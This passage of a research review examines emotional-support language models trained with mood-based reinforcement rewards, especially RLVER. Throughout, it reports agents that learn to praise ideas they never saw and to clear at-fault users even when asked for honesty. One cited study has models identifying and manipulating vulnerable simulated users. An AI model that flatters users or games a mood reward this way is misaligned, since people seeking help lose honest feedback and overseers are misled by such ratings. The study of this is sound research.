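where N is the number of times the agent used the strategy and EmoChange(s_i) is the change in the emotion score on the i-th occasion. The simulator can change the score by at most 10 points after a reply, so contributions run from −10 to +10.

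At the start of training, nearly every strategy had a negative contribution, including the empathetic ones, and tailored advice was at −4.0. In the PPO agent with reasoning, advice later had a positive contribution, though the agent still used it much less than empathy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent learned when and how to advise.

That may be right, but the formula can produce the same result without any improvement in the advice. The simulator gives one score change per reply, and the formula credits all of it to every strategy in the reply. Suppose the empathy in a reply would have raised the score by 5 points on its own and the advice would have lowered it by 2. The score rises by 3, and the formula credits advice with +3. As the agent used empathy in more of its replies, advice would have appeared alongside it more often and received the same credit. A fairer test would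 compare replies that contain both empathy and advice with replies that contain only empathy, at similar points in the conversation.

Separate ratings suggest that training on emotion scores improved the quality of the agents' solutions and didn't simply teach them to stop solving problems. A language model scored each agent from 1 to 5 on five abilities, and all four trained agents scored higher than the untrained model on all five. The PPO agent without reasoning had the highest score for crafting solutions (3.77). The PPO agent with reasoning scored highest on empathic depth (3.56) and on insight into the seeker's core problem (3.44).

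However, the rating measures how good an agent's solutions are, not how often it offers them. A gentle invitation to make a cup of tea can earn four points out of five if it suits the seeker's energy. The description of a perfect score includes returning gracefully to companionship when the seeker doesn't need advice, so an agent could improve its rating while making fewer suggestions. The criteria give less credit for questions. Simple follow-ups such as "And then?" earn two points out of five on the scale for guiding a conversation.

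The agent with the best solutions had the lowest benchmark score of the four, at 61.7. That could be because the simulator rewards understanding more than practical help, but four agents are too few to establish this, and the agent's unstable training could also explain its low score.

### What the simulated seekers wanted

The simulated seekers' hidden intentions were evenly split, so a rise in validation is better evidence about emotion scores in general than it would be if every seeker had wanted comfort.

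In half of the 500 training scenarios, the seeker wanted useful advice (58), help reflecting on their own part in what had happened (66), or a critical analysis of what had gone wrong or an explanation of why other people had acted as they did (126 combined). In the other half, the seeker wanted praise, a listener, deep empathy or agreement that they were not at fault. An agent that gave every seeker what they wanted would often have analyzed problems and given advice, yet problem analysis stayed low in every run.

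The prompts used to create and run the seekers help explain this. The scenario-writing prompt included an instruction that a character should pursue the hidden intention first, "rather than seeking specific advice", which is contradictory for the 58 seekers whose hidden intention was to get advice. The same prompt called for rules on which replies would raise or lower the character's mood, so a bias against advice could have entered those rules before training began. During the conversations, every seeker also had the goal of satisfying their "emotional value" through a heart-to-heart talk, whatever their hidden intention. General encouragement was often enough to get a positive response from the standard simulator.

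Scores from other models suggest that the simulator gives higher scores for empathy than for practical help, though not overwhelmingly. When Zhang and colleagues tested leading chat models on it, most of the top scorers had an empathetic style, including a version of GPT-4o at 79.9. But OpenAI's o3, which they classed as solution-focused, scored 62.7, about the same as the more empathetic Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.9. Practical help could therefore get a respectable score. Empathy may simply have been easier for a small model to learn.

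The agent's own prompt is another possible cause. Its stated goal was a better mood or a closer relationship, with no mention of understanding or solving the problem. A fixed prompt cannot by itself explain a change during training, but the reward may have taught the model to follow the prompt better than it did at first. A prompt that also included helping with the problem might have led to a different mix. Wang and colleagues did not train an agent with a neutral prompt, so their results cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the prompt.

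The agent also could not see what each seeker wanted, so it could either try to find out or settle on replies that most seekers would like well enough. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) re-ran RLVER's environment with different mixes of seekers and found that the mix, more than the emotion score itself, determined how readily the agent endorsed people.

### A stricter simulator

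Wang and colleagues also trained PPO agents with the stricter version of their simulator, in which general encouragement did not satisfy the simulated seekers. When they gave both simulators the same conversations and replies, the emotion score rose after 52.4% of replies in the standard simulator and 33.1% in the stricter one. Seekers in the stricter simulator also disclosed less of what they felt and needed (63.6% against 78.6% on a model-rated scale).

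Training with the stricter simulator did not improve practical help, even though half the seekers wanted analysis, reflection or advice. This suggests that easy approval of encouragement had not been holding it back. The agent with reasoning still improved in empathic depth and insight, but its score for crafting solutions declined. The agent without reasoning showed little or no improvement in any ability. Both also did worse on the benchmark than agents trained with the standard simulator, even when the stricter simulator ran the test.

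| PPO agent | Training simulator | Standard test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Standard | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| No reasoning | Stricter | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| With reasoning | Standard | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| With reasoning | Stricter | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Wang and colleagues think that solutions suffered because most training conversations never reached the point where a suggestion would have been appropriate. This is plausible, and it suggests a weakness in rewards based on final mood that is separate from how they value suggestions. An agent can learn to advise well only from conversations where it gets to give advice. If the seeker's mood collapses in the first few turns, the agent mostly learns how to get through the opening, and validation is a safe way to do that.

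However, the experiment made the seekers both harder to please and more secretive, and secrecy alone would make it difficult to give fitting advice. A simulator that was strict about its goals but disclosed them when asked would be a better test, because it would give the agent a clear reason to ask questions. Wang and colleagues also don't report strategy counts for the agents trained with the stricter simulator, so the decline is in the quality of solutions and not necessarily in their number.

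### Genuine empathy or easy comfort

Wang and colleagues describe the overall change as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and argue that the reward stopped the agent from using advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts. They have a good case, since the untrained model left 76% of its test seekers with a score below 10, and its tailored advice made them feel worse on average. Professional counsellors in PsyDial also gave fewer suggestions and more affirmation than ESConv's peer supporters did. The untrained model was so close to the solution end of the scale that some movement towards empathy was probably an improvement.

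An outside test gives mixed support for genuine empathy in RLVER agents, if that means understanding the seeker better. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the agents on simulated users who manipulate, escalate or press for unconditional validation. The PPO agent with reasoning scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size, and detected 47% more of the users' hidden intentions. But it did not differ significantly from the untrained model on a separate measure of how well it tracked users' emotional states. S K and colleagues caution that these results apply within this family of simulators and are not evidence about the model's internal understanding.

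The critical reading is that comfort is itself a low-effort shortcut, and two sample conversations in Wang and colleagues' paper show why someone might hold this view. In both, the seeker has presented an idea at work that their boss and colleagues disliked, and secretly wants sincere praise. The PPO agent with reasoning tells the seeker that ignoring their perspective is unfair and a loss for everyone, and later calls their behaviour leadership. When the seeker asks what to do next, it suggests talking privately with the boss or presenting the idea again with better framing, which fits the claim that it learned when to advise. The agent without reasoning is more practical from the start and offers to go through a written version of the idea. It then says "you've got a solid idea, really sharp stuff", and the seeker replies that this vote of confidence really helps.

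Neither agent asks what the idea was. In the first conversation, the boss had said that it lacked depth, and the agent can't know whether that was fair. Wang and colleagues chose these conversations to illustrate the two agents' styles, so the examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show a simulated seeker responding warmly to praise for an idea that the agent knew nothing about.

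## Validating feelings versus agreeing with the user

When an agent praises an idea it has never seen, it may lift the seeker's mood, but it is also judging the idea. The rise in praise and empathy during RLVER's training could therefore mean that the agent became kinder, more willing to agree, or both.

"Affirmation" can mean soothing a feeling, reframing the situation or endorsing the seeker's version of it. If a seeker is upset because her manager criticised her, an agent can soothe her and then either reframe the criticism or endorse her account of it. Two equally kind replies can therefore leave her with opposite views of her manager.

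### A seeker who is at fault

Soothing a seeker is easiest to distinguish from endorsing their account when the seeker is in the wrong. If a seeker's manager really did behave appallingly, endorsing the seeker's account would be accurate as well as comforting. Researchers therefore use posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault.

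One poster asks whether it is wrong to stop a newborn's grandparents from holding the baby because they refused flu shots, while giving priority to relatives who tried to get vaccinated. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna write two replies. Both begin by acknowledging how stressful it is to protect a newborn in flu season. One accepts the vaccination rule but objects that giving some relatives priority turns the rule into "a test of loyalty", and suggests that the grandparents visit in masks. The other calls the poster "an incredible parent" and the grandparents selfish.

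Pulipaka and colleagues built 50 such pairs of replies, 20 of them from posts where the forum had blamed the poster. They then ran a validation scorer from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to detect reassurance and empathy. It flagged all the replies with a justified conclusion and 96% of those that simply agreed. An agent could therefore give more warm replies without any change in how often it endorses people. Pulipaka and colleagues' own judge, which is designed to detect unjustified agreement, flagged none of the justified replies and 96% of those that simply agreed.

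Leaving out any acknowledgment of feelings is a poor remedy. Of 200 replies written this way, the validation scorer flagged only 2.5%, but 56.5% failed a separate test of whether the reply responded to what the person had shared.

Cheng and colleagues also measured endorsement directly. The eight models they tested, which are now old, sided with the poster in an average of 42% of cases where the forum had found the poster at fault. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The forum's verdict came from the top comment, so it reflects the judgment of one online community. Individual verdicts are therefore debatable, but this matters less when comparing two models on the same posts.

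### Soothe, Reframe and Endorse

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured all three behaviours in nearly 9,000 replies to Reddit posts. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each of 2,991 posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice, three times: once with no system prompt, once after being told in the system prompt that it was the writer's close friend, and once after being told there that it was the writer's licensed therapist.

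Two other language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, checked each reply for nine behaviours and rated the strength of any they found from 1 to 4. Factor analysis, which finds behaviours that tend to occur together, sorted the nine into three groups. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations each persona moved the group's score from that of the version with no prompt.

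| Group | Behaviours | How often each behaviour appeared | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating emotions, calming, affirming the person's worth | 80–93% | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, contradicting a judgment of blame | 68–85% | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | Treating guesses about motives as fact, agreeing about blame, raising the emotional intensity | 19–40% | +0.21 | −0.10 |

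The soothing and endorsement factors were almost uncorrelated (0.04), while soothing and reframing tended to occur together (0.31). The friend and therapist personas both made the model more comforting, but the friend persona made it agree more, whereas the therapist persona made it agree less. The friend's extra endorsement came mostly from accepting the writer's reading of events, which was 13 percentage points more common in its replies than in the therapist's. Agreement about blame was 7 points more common. After adjusting for length, the gap in endorsement between the two personas grew from about 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations, and the gap in soothing was no longer reliable.

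These shifts are modest, but they are relevant to RLVER, whose prompts told the agent that it was chatting with a friend. That role may explain some of the agent's readiness to take the seeker's side in the sample conversations. Distress probably adds to that readiness, since replies to venting scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on Endorse than replies to requests for advice, or 0.23 after adjusting for the posts' length, topic and negative emotion.

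Reframe is broader than challenge. It includes contradicting people who blame themselves, so "You didn't do anything wrong here" can count towards it. This may be why contradicting blame was also linked to the Soothe factor. A higher Reframe score could therefore reflect more forgiveness as well as more disagreement.

Endorsement is also hard for people to spot. Two clinically trained annotators agreed well on soothing (κ = 0.80) but only moderately on endorsement (κ = 0.40), though both model judges matched the experts' average fairly well (0.63 and 0.65). Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to read a post and its three replies. By majority vote, they caught only 18 of 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

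A reward based on such ratings would barely distinguish the two styles. However, the readers were judging replies to other people's problems, and someone in distress might react more strongly to agreement. People may also link warmth and flattery more closely than Chi and colleagues' behaviour counts do. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which reports four studies of how people and models rate sycophancy, warns that the qualities that make an AI seem understanding may also make it sycophantic.

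### Training with seekers who secretly want validation

Chi and colleagues varied the prompt but not the model's training. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang and colleagues used RLVER's environment to study the effects of training. Some of the simulated seekers in that environment privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. An agent could earn these seekers' approval by endorsing only them or by becoming more willing to endorse everyone.

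In RLVER's training pool, 24.6% of the seekers want validation. That matches the combined share of two groups in Wang and colleagues' list of 500 characters: 66 who want agreement that they are not at fault and 57 who want sincere praise.

The experimenters remixed the 500 profiles so that 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of seekers wanted validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RLVER's starting model, on each mix with GRPO. Each training step used 32 seekers with four conversations each, and the reward was the seeker's final emotion score. They used a fixed reward scale instead of dividing by each group's standard deviation, so that a given difference in reward had the same effect in every run. They trained one agent on the 12% mix and three on each of the others.

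The test used 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, half of them by posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. The agent wrote one reply to each post it was shown. In some versions the poster also asked for reassurance, and in others for honesty, with wording such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, then labelled each reply as endorsing the poster, challenging the poster or neither. A reply counted as endorsement only if it cleared the poster without naming any fault.

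This definition separates endorsement from warmth reasonably well. Two people labelled 150 of the replies, and on the 132 where they agreed, the models matched them at least 96% of the time. Of 52 replies that one annotator considered warm but critical of the poster, each model labelled only 7 as endorsement.

Before training, the model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters. The three agents trained without validation-seekers stayed at 34% to 36%. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training mix, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 3.1 points according to Qwen3.6 and 4.4 points according to Gemma-4.

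Asking for honesty did little to reduce the agents' endorsement of posters who were at fault. Before training, the request lowered endorsement by 3.7 points according to one judge's labels and 0.8 according to the other's. Across the six agents trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by an average of 12.7 points without the request and 11.1 points with it, based on Qwen3.6's labels. That difference is too small to show that the request gave any protection.

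The table shows the percentage-point rise under an honesty request for the five agents the team chose in advance for its main test. The Llama agent is a check on a different starting model.

| Agent | Qwen3.6's labels | Gemma-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 24.6% validation-seekers, run 1 | +13.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen, 24.6% validation-seekers, run 2 | +6.4 | +7.4 |
| Qwen, 50% validation-seekers, run 1 | +10.6 | +13.0 |
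| Qwen, 50% validation-seekers, run 2 | +20.9 | +25.2 |
| Llama, 50% validation-seekers | +19.2 | +21.8 |

Chance differences between runs were large. One agent trained on RLVER's own mix changed more than one trained with twice as many validation-seekers. The relationship with the mix therefore holds only on average, and a developer who trained a single agent could see a much smaller or larger effect.

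### A lower bar for everyone

Endorsing more people who are at fault could mean that an agent has become worse at recognising fault. It could also recognise fault as well as before but need less reason to take someone's side. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates these two explanations. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the agent endorses and F the share of at-fault posters. Then

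d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, measures how differently the agent treats the two groups. The criterion, c, is the bar for endorsement, and a lower value means that the agent endorses people more readily.

The untrained model endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault posters (d′ ≈ 0.69, c ≈ 0.07). Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by an average of 0.46 and raised d′ by an average of 0.12, measured with Qwen3.6's labels. Applied to the untrained model, those changes would raise endorsement to about 79% for not-at-fault posters and 50% for at-fault posters. The gap between the groups would hardly change, but the model would tell about half of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong.

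The lower bar for agreeing with users also helps some posters who had done nothing wrong, because they now get the support they deserve. That matters for people who blame themselves unfairly. It doesn't help people who need to apologise to someone, and the agent gives them much the same answer even when they ask for the truth.

### Ruling out other explanations

Endorsement rose with the share of validation-seekers in training even when Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same distance from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They made this comparison because agents trained with more validation-seekers also moved further from the starting model, so heavier training might have caused the rise. Distance alone had almost no effect. In agents trained without validation-seekers, endorsement changed by no more than 3 points at any stage of training.

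The emotion score itself might also have been responsible. To test this, the team replaced it with a language model's rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. The rater saw neither the seeker's hidden goal nor the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. On at-fault posters who asked for honesty, agents trained with 50% validation-seekers still endorsed 13.1 points more often than those trained with none. With the emotion score, the difference was 17.4 points. (Gemma-4's labels gave 18.4 and 20.8.)

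Changing the scorer therefore removed at most about a quarter of the effect, probably because the rater could still read the seeker's reactions. Its ratings correlated with the emotion scores at 0.76. This control shows that endorsement can spread without an explicit mood score, but it doesn't show that endorsement would spread without pleased seekers. With either reward, the agents trained without validation-seekers stayed close to the starting model, so rewarding a better mood did not by itself make them more likely to endorse people.

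The effect also held when the test was changed. In every agent trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose for at least three of four new wordings of the honesty request. Scores from a third judge, GLM-4-9B, showed a much smaller rise of 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. The agents were trained in Chinese and tested in English, but almost none of their replies mixed the two, so garbled language does not explain the result.

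The evidence from the second starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, is less clear. Endorsement under an honesty request rose by 18 to 22 points in agents trained with 50% validation-seekers, but it also rose by 6 points in one agent trained with none, so some of the increase had another cause.

### Why the habit spreads to people who did not want it

The agent could not see what each seeker wanted. Guesses based on the seeker's opening message were right only 63% of the time, with each type of seeker weighted equally. Without better information, the agent does best with replies that score well on average across all the seekers it might be talking to.

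A simple calculation shows how a minority can decide the outcome. Let q be the share of seekers who want endorsement, g the reward an endorsing reply gains with them, and l the reward it loses with everyone else. If the agent cannot tell them apart, endorsing everyone pays off when

q·g > (1 − q)·l.

In RLVER, where 24.6% of seekers want validation, this holds whenever the other seekers lose, on average, less than about a third of what the validation-seekers gain. If half the seekers wanted validation, the average loss would only have to be smaller than the average gain. Small losses are likely in RLVER because its standard simulated seekers are easy to please.

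*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats this averaging more generally. When the training data leaves out something that affects people's preferences, the model combines the preferences of different groups in a way that depends on the training method. Training on comparisons between pairs of replies gives less weight to very strong preferences, whereas training on numerical scores keeps their full weight, so a few seekers who care intensely about hearing that they were right can outweigh many who mildly prefer candour.

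*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related problem in which a biased reward can amplify agreement in models trained on human preferences. Zhang and colleagues link that account to their own results through the average reward gap between replies that agree with the user and replies that do not.

During training, the agent went from endorsing 71% of the seekers who wanted help reflecting on or analysing what had happened to endorsing 92% of them. Conversations with these seekers could in principle have taught it to be candid, but it rarely wrote a challenging reply that training could reinforce.

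The result was different in further runs where either the system prompt or the seeker's first message stated the seeker's goal. In these runs, 24.6% of seekers wanted validation, and the agents endorsed them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. When seekers stated other goals, the agents endorsed those at fault less often than the original model did, by 5 to 31 percentage points according to Qwen3.6.

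*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found similar targeting. Models trained on simulated user feedback learned to identify users who were vulnerable to manipulation, even when only 2% of users were, and behaved appropriately with the rest. An agent's knowledge of the user's goal therefore protects people who want candour, but the agent almost always agrees with people who want validation. Most real support-seekers do not state such a goal anyway.

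### The loss of challenge

When an agent endorses one more at-fault poster, that poster loses a chance to hear another view. The published figures track endorsement but do not give separate rates for challenge, so some of these endorsements may have replaced vague replies rather than challenges. The fall in challenge is therefore less certain than the rise in agreement, but both make it harder for a seeker to see their own part in a quarrel.

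Common tests would miss the change. On the same replies, Cheng and colleagues' validation score stayed roughly level or fell, because it counts most warm replies as validating even when they state that the poster is at fault. The Qwen agents' scores on a widely used sycophancy test changed by no more than about 4 points. Scores on the emotional-intelligence test EQ-Bench 3 did not vary consistently with the share of validation-seekers. A better test would score replies to at-fault and not-at-fault people separately and include people who ask for honesty.

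Released agents show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared six published empathetic models with their starting models. Five endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty more often than their starting models did. The rise was only 3.1 or 5.6 points, depending on the judge, for RLVER's GRPO agent without reasoning, but Kardia-R1's endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%. The exception was MINT-4B, one of two models for which the team had predicted a rise. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the mix of seekers, because the models also differ in their data, rewards and training methods.

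All of these tests used a single reply, so they may miss part of the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues ran conversations with five replies each and found that 94% of the sycophantic failures their judge cited came after the first reply, often when the user pressed the point. An agent that challenges a seeker once and then backs down would look better in a single-reply test than in a conversation.

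Penalising endorsement during training has not worked reliably. When Zhang and colleagues penalised it for seekers who wanted reflection or analysis, endorsement fell in one run and rose in another, and the results were mixed in a third. They argue that the agent can already tell the cases apart and only its threshold for endorsing needs to change, so they recommend checking the mix of simulated users or adding users who reward being challenged.

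### Whether empathy is to blame

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that training models to be warm makes them less accurate and more sycophantic, and so too ready to agree with users. The paper points out that earlier work had not separated the effects of a warm tone from those of further training on chat data.

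They fine-tuned three models with about eight billion parameters on 15,870 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. One version of the conversations kept the original answers, another had answers rewritten to be warm, and a third had answers whose tone matched the topic. If warmth alone caused the problem, training on the original answers should have done little harm. The table compares the results of training on the first two versions, as percentage scores on mathematics and on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

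| Model and test | Before | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 39 | 25 | 41 |
| Llama, honesty | 50 | 34 | 42 |
| Qwen3, mathematics | 83 | 84 | 80 |
| Qwen3, honesty | 31 | 63 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), mathematics | 82 | 55 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), honesty | 68 | 42 | 57 |

Where scores fell sharply, training on the original answers lowered them at least as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that scores fell mainly because the casual multi-turn chats didn't match the tasks in the tests. Most of the drops were smaller with 4,803 training examples that resembled those tasks.

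The same experiment also linked constant warmth to lower honesty. With the task-like examples, the uniformly warm versions of Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 27%, 22% and 55% on the honesty test, while versions that used warmth only for emotional support scored 42%, 51% and 62%. The uniformly warm versions were also less honest than the untrained models. Warmth may not explain most of the lost accuracy, but applying it to every kind of question seems to make models less honest under pressure.

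Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and a reward for empathy. The model received a description of a person, their situation and one message, then wrote a short analysis followed by a reply. Another language model scored how well the analysis captured the person's perspective (a), how warmly and well the reply communicated (b) and whether it met the person's unspoken need (c). After rescaling, the empathy reward was the harmonic mean,

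R = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which falls steeply if any one score is low. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 give a reward of 0.5, though their ordinary average is 0.75. The full reward also included a penalty for long answers and a smaller term for clarity, objectivity and other qualities.

After 500 steps of training with an empathy reward, the model's score on a test of counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its mathematics score did not change. Its factual recall score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%. This was a single run of one model, with no comparison run using a different reward, so it cannot show whether the empathy reward caused those losses.

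Sycophancy hardly changed. The model gave the non-sycophantic answer 3.6% of the time before training and 3.1% afterwards. Because it already agreed with users on almost every question, the test left little room for sycophancy to rise, so the result is weak evidence that rewarding empathy is safe.

According to both studies, a kinder tone alone doesn't explain why agents agree more readily. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on seekers' emotional reactions, and the agents did not become more likely to endorse people who were at fault, as long as nobody in training secretly wanted validation. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers must target agreement-seeking explicitly, because improving tone doesn't remove it.

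Shi and colleagues attribute lost accuracy to unsuitable training data, while Zhang and colleagues attribute a model's greater readiness to endorse users to the mix of seekers. They name different causes mainly because they studied different harms. The empathy-trained model's sycophancy score barely changed, but this does not contradict the user-mix experiment, because that model never talked with a simulated seeker who had a hidden wish to be right. The multiple-choice questions in the sycophancy test also didn't cover whether someone had behaved badly towards a friend or relative, which is where Zhang and colleagues found the change.

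Tests on newer and larger models suggest that developers can reduce agreement, though not eliminate it, without losing warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a prompt to put accuracy first cut the share of conversations in which Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised the share in which it failed to respond properly to the person's feelings from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both honesty and proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy to 24.9% and almost eliminated the cold replies. They had tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

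## Trained agents that kept or gained questions and suggestions

RLVER's training raised validation, but some other agents gave better-rated suggestions after training, and one came to favour questions. These results would be evidence against a drift towards validation only if the reward measured mood and the researchers also measured how often the agent used each strategy. None of the agents below meets both conditions.

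### Training on emotion and training on values

Kim and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one to raise the seeker's positive emotion and one to reinforce the seeker's values. The emotion reward was the sum of a critic's mood scores for the seeker's next three messages. The value reward counted how often those messages expressed the values the agent was trying to encourage, such as caring for others. The agent can therefore score highly on the value reward when a seeker resolves to do something difficult but still sounds unhappy.

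Both agents were first trained to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played the supporter, then trained on preferences with DPO. Kim and colleagues tested them on 120 new simulated seekers. Using scales from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini rated the agents' skills and estimated how strong the seeker's negative feelings were at the end.

| Rating | Emotion, before DPO | Emotion, after DPO | Values, before DPO | Values, after DPO |
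|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the problem | 4.83 | 4.85 | 4.85 | 4.90 |
| Comforting | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.90 | 4.95 |
| Suggestions | 4.51 | 4.74 | 4.72 | 4.80 |
| Sharing experience | 3.64 | 4.05 | 3.76 | 3.85 |
| Remaining distress | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.75 |

The rating for suggestions rose from 4.51 to 4.74 under this short-horizon mood reward, although the simple version of the worry predicts that such a reward would make practical help worse. The rating for comforting was already near the maximum and barely changed.

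The value-trained agent scored slightly higher on suggestions (4.80) and left less distress (1.75 against 1.86), but neither difference was statistically significant. It was also the best of 16 versions that Kim and colleagues trained with different horizons, discount factors and other settings. The 16 versions averaged 4.74 for suggestions and 1.87 for remaining distress, almost exactly the emotion-trained agent's scores. These results give little reason to think that reinforcing values produces better suggestions or more relief than reinforcing emotion.

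The rise in the suggestion rating is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Kim and colleagues did not build the DPO reply pairs to compare strategies. At each turn, one candidate reply drew on a reference comment from a model trained on supportive Reddit threads, and the other did not. The reward determined which reply the agent was trained to prefer, so suggestions, validation and questions were compared with one another only when the two replies happened to differ in that way. Kim and colleagues list the choice of strategy among the factors their simulations did not vary.

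In the conversations that GPT-4o-mini generated for the value-trained agent, switching the reference on or off changed the share of self-disclosure more than the shares of suggestions or questions. The emotion-trained agent's rating for sharing experience also rose more than its other ratings, so DPO may mainly have taught it to use more Reddit-style stories.

The ratings also reflect how useful and relevant the judge found the suggestions, not how often the agent made them, so an agent could score higher by making fewer, better ones. Other strategies also seem to affect the rating. When Kim and colleagues stopped the value-trained agent from using self-disclosure and substituted its next most likely strategy, the suggestion rating fell from 4.80 to 4.60, even though the change should have left the number of suggestions the same or increased it. GPT-4o-mini's suggestion ratings also correlated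 only moderately with those of two therapists (0.42 over 60 conversations).

The rating for exploring the problem is an even weaker measure of how often an agent asks questions. GPT-4o-mini itself scored 4.83 on it with the same kind of prompt that produced the training conversations, in which it rarely asked questions. GPT-4o-mini also flagged 23 of 40 of the value-trained agent's weaker conversations as needing more exploration of the seeker's problems, which suggests that the agent still explored too little in them.

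### Choosing strategies for their long-run value

*Convert Language Model into a Value-based Strategic Planner* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from RLVER's) describes a system that plans several turns ahead. The planner, straQ*, is a one-billion-parameter language model. Its input is the seeker's situation, emotion and conversation so far, followed by the eight ESConv strategies as a multiple-choice question. Its raw score for each option serves as Q(c, a), the estimated long-run value of using strategy a after conversation c. A larger Llama model then writes a reply using the strategy with the highest value.

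Like DialogXpert, straQ* learns these estimates by Q-learning, but from recorded conversations. For each turn, training minimises

[ r + γ · max_a′ Q̄(c′, a′) − Q(c, a) ]²,

where r is the reward for the turn, c′ is the conversation after the seeker's next message, γ is the discount factor, and Q̄ is a copy of the model that training refreshes only occasionally, to keep the target stable.

Wang and colleagues tried two rewards, neither of which measures distress. The first was GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 5, of how suitable each human supporter's reply in ESConv was. The second gave the human supporter's strategy a higher reward than a randomly chosen alternative. GPT-4's average ratings were almost identical for suggestions (3.77) and affirmation (3.76), and somewhat lower for questions (3.54). Rewarding an agent with these ratings gives it little reason to replace advice with validation, so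 straQ* is useful mainly as evidence about planning and can't show what a mood reward would do.

The straQ* planner brought the strategy mix closer to the human one. Preference bias measures how lopsidedly a model departs from human choices. Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own had a bias of 1.61. When straQ* chose the strategies, the bias fell to 0.57 under the GPT-4 reward and 0.80 under the imitation reward. Agreement with the human supporter's choice rose from 11.8% to 41.2% and 46.8%, respectively.

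Most of this improvement seems to come from having a separate planner that learns from human labels, and probably little of it comes from looking ahead. When Wang and colleagues trained the planner to predict the human's strategy, without Q-learning, it agreed with the humans 46.2% of the time and had a bias of 0.69.

The results for individual strategies are more informative about questions. The table compares the accuracy of straQ*, trained with the GPT-4 reward, and a Llama model fine-tuned directly on ESConv.

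| Strategy | Fine-tuned Llama | straQ* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 57.5% | 71.1% |
| Providing suggestions | 75.2% | 69.1% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 20.1% | 36.6% |
| Reflection of feelings | 1.6% | 40.9% |
| Self-disclosure | 2.4% | 29.9% |
| Information | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 18.5% | 9.0% |
| Others | 23.2% | 45.9% |

The strengths behind the bias score show which strategies each model overused, something accuracy doesn't measure. The fine-tuned model strongly favoured suggestions, with a strength of 4.12 against 1.60 for questions. Under straQ*, suggestions fell to 0.60 and questions rose to 2.43, the highest of the eight strategies. (The published strengths for straQ* should add up to 8 but don't, so their order is more trustworthy than their size.) When straQ* chose a different strategy from the human, it tended to ask a question. This is the clearest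 case of a trained agent shifting towards questions, and its reward was unrelated to mood.

Wang and colleagues also varied the discount factor. The planner's strategy accuracy peaked at one setting and the replies' similarity to human wording at another. They explain that similarity depends more on the current reward than on future ones, which implies that it peaked at the lower discount factor. They don't report how many questions the agent asked at each setting, so this experiment doesn't test whether a longer horizon keeps the agent asking questions.

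### The drinking example

One of the paper's sample conversations illustrates the planner's long-run values. A seeker says that drinking has been affecting their marriage. With straQ*, the agent restates the problem, acknowledges how hard it must be, and then praises the seeker for cutting down. The untrained Llama model asks to hear more about the drinking, then twice summarises the situation and asks whether the summary is right. The table gives each reply's GPT-4 score and long-run value.

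| Turn | straQ* | Score | Value | Untrained Llama | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the problem | 3 | 10.1 | Restates it and asks for more | 4 | 8.0 |
| 2 | Reflects the feeling | 4 | 8.3 | Asks if its summary is fair | 3 | 4.7 |
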